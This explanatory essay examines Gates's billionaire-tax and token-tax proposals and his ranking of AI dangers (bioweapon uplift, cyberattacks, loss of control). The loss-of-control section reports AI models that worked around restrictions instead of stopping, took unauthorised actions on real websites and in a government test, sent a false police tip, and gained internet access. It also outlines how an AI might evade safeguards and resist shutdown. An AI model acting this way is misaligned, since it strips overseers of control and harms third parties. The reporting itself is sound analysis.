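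The family correction deserves more weight because it is sound in principle, and whether billionaires pay more or less than the average American depends heavily on how large it should be. The dispute is also part of a longer one over the income share of the top 1%. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace three quarters of their disagreement with Splinter and Gerald Auten over that share to eight differences in method.

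The 400 gave away about 11% of their income a year. Counting those gifts as a voluntary tax would raise Balkir and colleagues' rate to 35%, above the national average. But donors choose where their gifts go, so the money would fund unemployment benefits only if they chose that.

### Which taxes would reach the founder

The next table applies the main remedies to the same founder, whose shares are now worth $110 billion and who sells $1 billion of them during the year. The rates on gains include a 3.8% federal tax on investment income.

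| Tax | Owed that year | Gates's position |
|---|---|---|
| Current tax on the sale, 23.8% | $238 million | Too low |
| Sale taxed at the top rate on ordinary income, 40.8% | $408 million | Backed in 2019 and 2023 |
| Unrealised gain taxed at 23.8% | $2.38 billion | Suggested a tax on fortunes held for ten years or more |
| Estate tax of 55% | Nothing until death | Backed repeatedly |
| Annual wealth tax of 2% | $2.2 billion | No rate endorsed |
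| One-off wealth tax of 5% | $5.5 billion | No rate endorsed |

Raising the rate on capital gains is the simplest change, but it gives rich people another reason not to sell. A founder who holds shares until death never pays capital gains tax on them. The reform would work much better if Congress also ended the reset at death and taxed the gains as if the shares had been sold. Federal policy may move the other way. Fortune reported in March 2026 that a capital gains tax cut proposed by the Trump administration could add nearly $1 trillion to the national debt within a decade.

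A yearly tax on unrealised gains removes the incentive to delay selling, but share prices can fall after the tax is paid. If the founder paid $2.38 billion on a $10 billion rise and the shares then lost $10 billion, the government would have to refund the tax or let the founder set the loss against later gains. Shares in a private company also have no daily price, and a founder with little cash might have to sell part of the company to pay the tax. The government could let such owners defer the tax, with interest, until they sell.

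Valuing estates more strictly would strengthen the estate tax more than raising its rate to 55%. If estates continued to declare 39% of a fortune and deduct more than half of that, the higher rate would raise the tax on the richest unmarried Americans from about 7% of their wealth to under 10%. Gates argues that the tax should break up dynasties, and told Perry that families should not keep the economic and political power of a fortune their great-grandfather made. His own estate would owe relatively little even at 55%, since nearly all of it will go to charity.

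A wealth tax applies even to fortunes that never produce taxable income, but its yearly rate can look deceptively small. A 2% tax takes about a third of the return on a fortune earning 6% a year. An 8% tax, the top rate in a Sanders plan that Pringle described in 2024, takes more than the entire return. Gates's worry about "killing the goose that laid the golden egg" is much more plausible at 8% than at 2%.

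A federal wealth tax might also be unconstitutional. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be impractical for a tax on billionaires because rates would have to be enormous in states with few of them. Lawyers disagree about whether a wealth tax counts as direct, and the Supreme Court has not decided. Higher taxes on realised gains would not have to be divided this way.

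### California votes no

California came closest to taxing billionaires' wealth. Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% on most of what they owned, including their companies. They could have paid 1% a year for five years, plus a small charge for the delay (*Galle, Gamage & Shanske*, TaxProf Blog, 2026). The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care.

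California voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax. In June, the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but this did not win his support.

The same voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, a countermeasure billionaires had put on the ballot, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang reported in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026). It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators can't override the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), so the union, which plans to try again in 2028, would also have to undo it.

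Opponents argued that the tax would drive the rich away, Kaplow (2026) reported in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*. Some left before the vote. The measure applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so anyone who wanted to avoid it had to move before knowing whether it would pass. In March, Fortune reported in a headline that six people had left over the proposal, taking $27 billion in potential revenue with them. That is more than a quarter of the union's estimate, and at a 5% rate it implies a combined fortune of about $540 billion.

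The size of the fortunes that leave therefore matters much more than the number of people. California also loses income tax every year when a billionaire leaves, and it depends heavily on its richest residents for that tax. But Balkir and colleagues found that the richest 400 paid only about 0.6% of their wealth a year in federal, state and local income tax combined, so a one-time 5% charge equals more than eight years of those payments. The state could lose quite a few billionaires and still gain more than it lost for a long time, though a few very large departures would change the result.

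*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimates the measure's revenue in detail. The paper discloses that Saez had given the campaign unpaid advice on the measure's design, so the estimates come from people with ties to one side.

LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that Californians voted on five tax questions and approved one on high earners, which indefinitely extends a tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington, Gates's home state, upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a higher rate for millionaires. Surgeons and executives pay these taxes every year, but a founder pays them only when selling shares or receiving other income.

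### France, Norway, Sweden and Denmark

France considered a minimum tax designed by the economist Gabriel Zucman, one of Balkir's co-authors. Anyone worth more than €100 million would have had to pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Someone with €1 billion who already paid €5 million in income tax would have owed another €15 million.

The National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, passed the tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June. The Assembly then voted it down 228 to 172 during the budget debate that October. Zucman expected the tax to raise about €20 billion a year, but other economists expected closer to €5 billion because they thought owners would leave or restructure their holdings.

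Billionaires also face low tax rates in several European countries. French billionaires pay about 2% of their economic income in individual income tax, compared with 11% for the richest Americans. Many Europeans keep shares in personal holding companies, which can receive dividends without passing them on to the owner. The United States has penalised that arrangement since the 1930s. Balkir and colleagues cite total effective tax rates of 26% for French billionaires and under 20% for Dutch ones, with similar figures for Sweden and Norway.

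A wealth tax can lead rich people to move abroad, as it did in Norway. The country raised its top rate to 1.1% in 2022, and more than 30 very wealthy Norwegians left that year, many of them for Switzerland. The industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke was the best known. Norway later tightened its tax on the unrealised gains of owners who move abroad.

Broader data suggest a smaller effect. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and co-authors used official records to study changes in wealth taxes in Sweden and Denmark. They found that raising the top rate by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run, with only small effects on the wider economy. The taxpayers they studied were roughly the richest 2% of the population, most of whom have jobs and families that tie them to a place. Billionaires can move more easily, and when so few people pay most of the tax, a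 single departure can noticeably reduce revenue.

None of this evidence applies very well to a federal US tax. Californians can avoid a state tax by moving to Nevada or Florida, and Norwegians can avoid their country's tax by moving to Switzerland. But the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and wealthy people who renounce their citizenship generally owe tax on their unrealised gains as though they had sold all their assets. A national tax like the one Gates supports would therefore lose fewer billionaires than California's, though its constitutionality is in doubt.

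### Why he doesn't simply pay more

The US Treasury accepts gifts, so Gates could give it $26 billion voluntarily, and critics have long asked why he doesn't. According to GOBankingRates, he replies that even his whole fortune would not noticeably reduce the national deficit. Federal spending is roughly $7 trillion a year, so $26 billion would cover less than a day and a half.

That answer alone isn't enough, because the same $26 billion could do a great deal of good in a smaller programme. A better answer is that supporting a rule for everyone doesn't oblige a person to follow it alone, so someone can consistently vote for higher taxes and pay only what the law requires. A tax on all billionaires could fund programmes that one donor can't, and it would leave them about as rich relative to one another as they were before.

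Taxes and philanthropy also fund different causes. The Gates Foundation planned to give away $9 billion in 2026, according to Fortune, so $26 billion is nearly three years of its giving. Most of the foundation's money goes to global health, while only about 1% of the federal budget has typically gone to foreign aid, which the government has recently cut heavily. If Gates had paid $40 billion in tax, many of those who lost out would probably have been poor people outside the United States. He seems to accept this, since he told the Financial Times that the rich should give from "whatever's left over" after new taxes.

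The figures support Gates's view that philanthropy can't serve as the safety net. The richest 400 Americans had wealth equal to about 20% of US output in 2025, or roughly $6 trillion, and in 2018–2020 they gave away 0.6% of their wealth a year. At that rate, they would give about $36 billion a year to all causes combined. That would roughly cover what regular unemployment insurance paid out in 2025, a fairly calm year, but only about 3% of the $1.1 trillion a year needed if unemployment reached 25%.

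Charitable giving is also voluntary and often slow. Donors can set up a foundation, take the tax deduction immediately and spend the money over decades, but a laid-off clerk needs help within weeks.

### How much of AI's gains these taxes would reach

Gates argues for taxing billionaires in an age of AI because the gains will go mostly to people who own shares. Pringle cites Federal Reserve data showing that the richest 1% own more than half of the stock market, but that figure covers only stock held by American households. Foreigners, pension funds and charities own much of the rest, and US capital gains tax mostly doesn't apply to them. Researchers at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington think tank, have estimated that only about a quarter of US corporate stock is held in accounts whose owners owe tax on gains.

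If AI added $10 trillion to the value of American companies, an estimated $2.5 trillion of the gain would belong to taxable owners. If they sold enough each year to realise 5% of that $2.5 trillion, the government would collect 23.8% of $125 billion, or about $30 billion a year. Taxing gains like wages, as Gates proposes, would raise that to $51 billion if nobody sold less in response. Some owners would sell less, so the actual increase would be smaller.

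A 2% annual tax on the $6 trillion held by the richest 400 would in theory raise $120 billion a year, about 20 times what a 3% tax on $200 billion of AI sales would raise. But if owners valued their assets as low as unmarried members of the group have valued their estates, revenue would drop to about $47 billion. The full $120 billion would cover a ninth of the cost of income support at 25% unemployment.

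Charitable giving may also shrink the tax base. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they donate shares directly, neither a higher capital gains rate nor a 55% estate tax will apply to the gain on them. A wealth tax would apply only while they still held the shares, so donors could avoid it by fulfilling their pledges early.

Share prices may also be a poor measure of who benefits from AI. If competition forces AI companies to cut their prices, much of the gain will go to the businesses and households that use AI, and little of it will add to anyone's fortune. A tax on billionaires would miss that money, while a broad consumption tax would collect some of it when people spent what they saved from lower prices.

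## The dangers Gates called most urgent

Gates ranks the dangers of AI by how soon he expects them. He thinks terrorists could already use it to make a pathogen, and criminals are starting to use it to break into computers. He also thinks humans could lose control of it within a few years. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, which AI has made cheaper and more frequent. AI models give expert-level advice on biology, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, models from mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners do the lab work.

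### From "an even greater risk" to 50 times

In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates called bioterrorism by a non-government group using open source AI "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). By August he put the risk at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic. In late September he said AI was powerful enough to cause a billion deaths (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). He added that small groups could now attempt to make a pathogen worse than smallpox, an effort that once took the resources of a state.

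In his October interview with the Observer, Gates put bioterrorism and cyberattacks first and loss of control later. In November he said that open models increase the biological danger and that the Trump administration was holding back international efforts against it, according to גינזבורג (2026), in *ביל גייטס*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. In a December letter, he asked Congress to adopt a seven-step AI agenda within 100 days. Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, reports that the letter is about people gaining abilities that only major nations used to have, rather than about machines turning on humanity.

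Tech Brew gave no basis for the figure of 50, which is hard to reconcile with Gates's earlier estimates. In January 2025 he put the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at 10% to 15%, Fortune (2025) reported. Fifty times that is 500% to 750%, which can't be a probability. If the 50 multiplies the expected number of events instead, it implies one or two attacks a year and at least a 73% chance of one in any given year.

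Gates may have been weighing deaths as well as likelihood. Covid killed roughly 20 million people, and a billion deaths would be 50 times as many. On that reading, a catastrophic attack would be about as likely as a natural pandemic but far deadlier. The figures fit this reading, but Gates may not have intended it, and a 10% chance of a billion deaths within four years would still be an extraordinary claim.

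### What AI adds to an attacker's knowledge

Making a biological weapon takes information, a workable plan, practical skill and materials. Much of the information is already online. An AI model can also explain it at the reader's level, adapt a plan to their circumstances and suggest why an experiment failed, which previously required an experienced colleague.

Developers began to treat this as a serious possibility in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Its system card, a technical report published with the model, describes a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%.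 In July 2025 OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" risk category for biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It kept its main models in that category into 2026.

In November 2025, Anthropic ran a harder test of Claude Opus 4.5, this time with experts. The model helped them more than its predecessors had, but the experts' plans still contained errors that would have made the plans fail.

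Independent tests also suggest that AI models have practical knowledge of virology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task.

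In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), safeguards did not stop novices from getting such help. Novices who used AI models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as those who did not, and about 90% of the AI users reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

These studies all measured answers or written plans. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead tested laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little experience attempted tasks that together simulated producing a virus, after being randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

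The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. If AI did make success 1.4 times as likely at each of five successive steps, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. The trial was too small to detect or rule out such an effect on people who rarely succeed at all.

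### Laboratory skill and materials

Sceptics think the laboratory result matters most. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traced the troubles of past weapons programmes largely to tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Even the Soviet Union, with thousands of trained staff, struggled to move work from one site to another.

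Terrorists have had little success with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody. It did kill more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that their sender was an experienced government scientist. A beginner would also need equipment and materials, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers.

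*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey for the research organisation RAND, disputes the importance of tacit knowledge. It argues that people can put much of this knowledge into words and that models from 2024 could already guide a user through steps that supposedly depended on it. AI may also weaken checks on materials. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could evade the screening software DNA companies use, though updates enabled the software to catch most of the variants it had missed.

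The historical cases are also a weaker guide to what happens when AI can give advice at every step. Aum's scientists had no such help, and the participants in the 2025 trial used AI considerably less capable than the models of late 2026. But nobody has published evidence that AI can enable an untrained person to build a weapon that kills hundreds of millions, and Gates's statement that this ability "exists today" goes well beyond the evidence. The danger is more plausible for people who already have laboratory training and lack one or two specialist skills, and they far outnumber weapons experts.

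The date Gates gives is also odd, at least for biology. Constantin reported Gates's view that AI passed the biological and hacking thresholds in early 2026, but models had passed the developers' own precautionary thresholds for biology by mid-2025. His date fits hacking better. OpenAI first put a model in its "High" category for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model that April because it could launch cyberattacks.

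### Cyberattacks: cheaper and more frequent

Gates argued in his August essay that a model that finds a flaw for a company to fix can also help a criminal hacker exploit it, and that attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can repair the weaknesses. Defenders have to test a repair and install it on every vulnerable machine, while an attacker needs only one machine they missed.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an early case in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and said a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

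AI-assisted cyberattacks were common by autumn 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

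Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage even if the methods aren't new. Suppose an attempt on a small company costs a criminal $500 in labour, and one attempt in 200 succeeds and brings in $40,000. The average return is $200, so the criminal loses money and looks for richer victims. If AI cuts the cost to $50, each attempt makes an average profit of $150, and thousands of small firms, schools and clinics become worth attacking. These organisations often haven't followed the good practice the agency recommends.

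On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had also been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is clearer evidence of what attackers want than of what they have achieved, since a campaign can target a sector without succeeding.

On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, so a serious break could expose bank transfers or let a criminal pass off malicious software as a genuine update. The companies did not name the algorithms or share their methods. They see no immediate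 threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies have brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

This partly supports Gates, because AI has found new weaknesses in systems that experts had studied for years, which goes beyond doing familiar attacks more cheaply. It also partly counts against him, because the developers found the weaknesses first and told the US government before the public, giving defenders a head start. The value of that head start depends on how quickly others adopt the new standards and how long it takes someone with a comparable model to find the same weaknesses.

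### What loss of control means

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct it, correct it or shut it down. The loss is small and temporary if a system does something its operators forbade and they then stop it. Gates worries that a lasting loss could come in the late 2020s, with AI systems acting against people's wishes and nobody having a clear way to regain control.

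Small losses of control have already occurred. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, according to Fortune, a smaller Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and didn't learn its source until two months later. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

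OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic had also halted the training of some unreleased models, after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

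Gates said in August that he was already seeing a lack of control he had thought was many years away, TNW reported. These cases fit that description, but they don't show that a lasting loss of control is close. The companies found the behaviour, stopped the work and changed their systems. Gates said in September that AI could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. But Anthropic's case shows that a company can take months to notice what its model did, and a more capable model could do more in that time.

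### How "late 2020s" compares with other forecasts

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach a given ability, but a lasting loss of control would require more than ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a longer timeline in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month, with about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029 and full automation most likely around 2040.

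For people to lose control, such an AI would also have to pursue something they don't want, evade their safeguards and resist their attempts to regain control. If the chance of all that is one in ten once AI is better than the experts, the AI Futures range gives a 3.5% to 6.5% chance that AI capable of causing a lasting loss of control arrives by the end of 2027, and Erdil's forecast gives 2% by the end of 2028. The one in ten is invented, and many researchers would choose a much higher or lower number. On these numbers, the two forecasts disagree less about this danger than about timing, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the safeguards will work.

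Gates's use of "could" is reasonable because his date is well within the range of current forecasts. Even Erdil's estimate would justify preparing now, since international agreements usually take years.

### Mandatory testing and records

Gates wants governments to review any AI system that someone could use to design new molecules and start a pandemic. He told Weise that he would happily debate anyone who opposed this, and that the voluntary measures under discussion at the White House left him dumbfounded. He also wants developers to monitor their systems and keep records that let the authorities see how people use them.

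A government could test a model before release by asking specialists to draw out its most dangerous abilities, first with its safeguards on, then with them off. If the model proved dangerous, the government could require stronger safeguards, limit access to vetted laboratories or refuse permission to release it. Such testing takes time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, but under the voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June, the government asks for models no more than 30 days before release. Written tests are much quicker, but they are better at measuring knowledge than what a beginner can do with it.

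Records of how people use AI would help with misuse that testers fail to foresee. Gates thinks a kill switch can't prevent such tragedies by itself, because someone first has to notice what a user is doing. Anthropic was able to investigate the 2025 hackers and ban their accounts because they were using its own service. But keeping records would reduce privacy, since they would also contain questions from patients, lawyers and journalists. Governments would need rules about who may search the records and why.

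Neither remedy works well once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and use it without leaving a record, and nobody can recall the copies. Testing would therefore matter most before an open release. But open models let hospitals keep data on their own computers and let defenders study attacks cheaply. A US ban also would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing theirs.

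### An international agreement

Gates therefore also wants international agreements with clear criteria for monitoring and restricting the most extreme risks. GeekWire lists three models for the organisation that would oversee these agreements, each suited to a different part of the problem.

Nuclear inspectors check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Their work is manageable because that material is scarce and hard to make. A trained AI model can be copied in minutes, but the advanced chips and large data centres needed to train one are easier to find than the copies. Inspectors could check what those centres are training, though they would have to avoid learning commercial secrets.

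Aviation authorities certify a type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and investigators publish what they learn from accidents. This approach suits the testing of commercial AI models, and a duty to report incidents might have shortened the Philadelphia police's two-month wait. The ozone treaties gave countries an incentive to join by restricting trade in the damaging chemicals with non-members and helping poorer members pay for substitutes. Governments could similarly limit sales of advanced chips to countries outside an AI agreement.

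In his essay, Gates urged the countries that host the leading AI developers or control critical parts of the supply chain to begin meeting at once. Their small number should make an agreement easier, but each would fear that the others were cheating. The Soviet Union secretly cheated for years on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975 and still has no inspection system.

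### Why a token tax would not help much

Gates proposed the token tax to help workers, and it would be a poor defence against terrorists or hackers.

A tax discourages a use when the price matters to the user. Running ten agents for 30 days at the earlier example's rate of $112.50 a day each would cost an attacker $33,750, and a 3% tax would add about $1,000. Someone planning a mass killing or a theft of millions would barely notice the increase. Many attackers wouldn't pay the tax at all, because those the British agency described use open models or illicitly resold access.

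The tax would also fall mostly on people who do no harm with AI, since they make up nearly all of its users. Defenders may use more tokens than attackers because they have to search all of their software for flaws. A charge per tonne works for factory smoke because each tonne does roughly the same damage whoever emits it. The damage from AI misuse comes from very few users, and the harm they cause has little to do with how many tokens they use. A tax on sales would not apply to the internal tests in which Claude took its unintended actions.

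Slowing AI development as a whole could help with all three dangers, but a low tax would hardly slow it. If AI sales double every year and a 3% tax comes entirely out of developers' revenue, growth would replace the lost revenue in about 16 days. A tax high enough to cause a long delay would push more customers towards untaxed open models, which are the hardest to monitor.

The revenue could do more good than the tax itself. A 3% tax on $200 billion of sales would raise $6 billion a year, enough to pay for a good deal of disease surveillance, vaccine research and security work at hospitals and water companies. But Gates has promised the money to displaced workers, and it would be too little to help even them very much.
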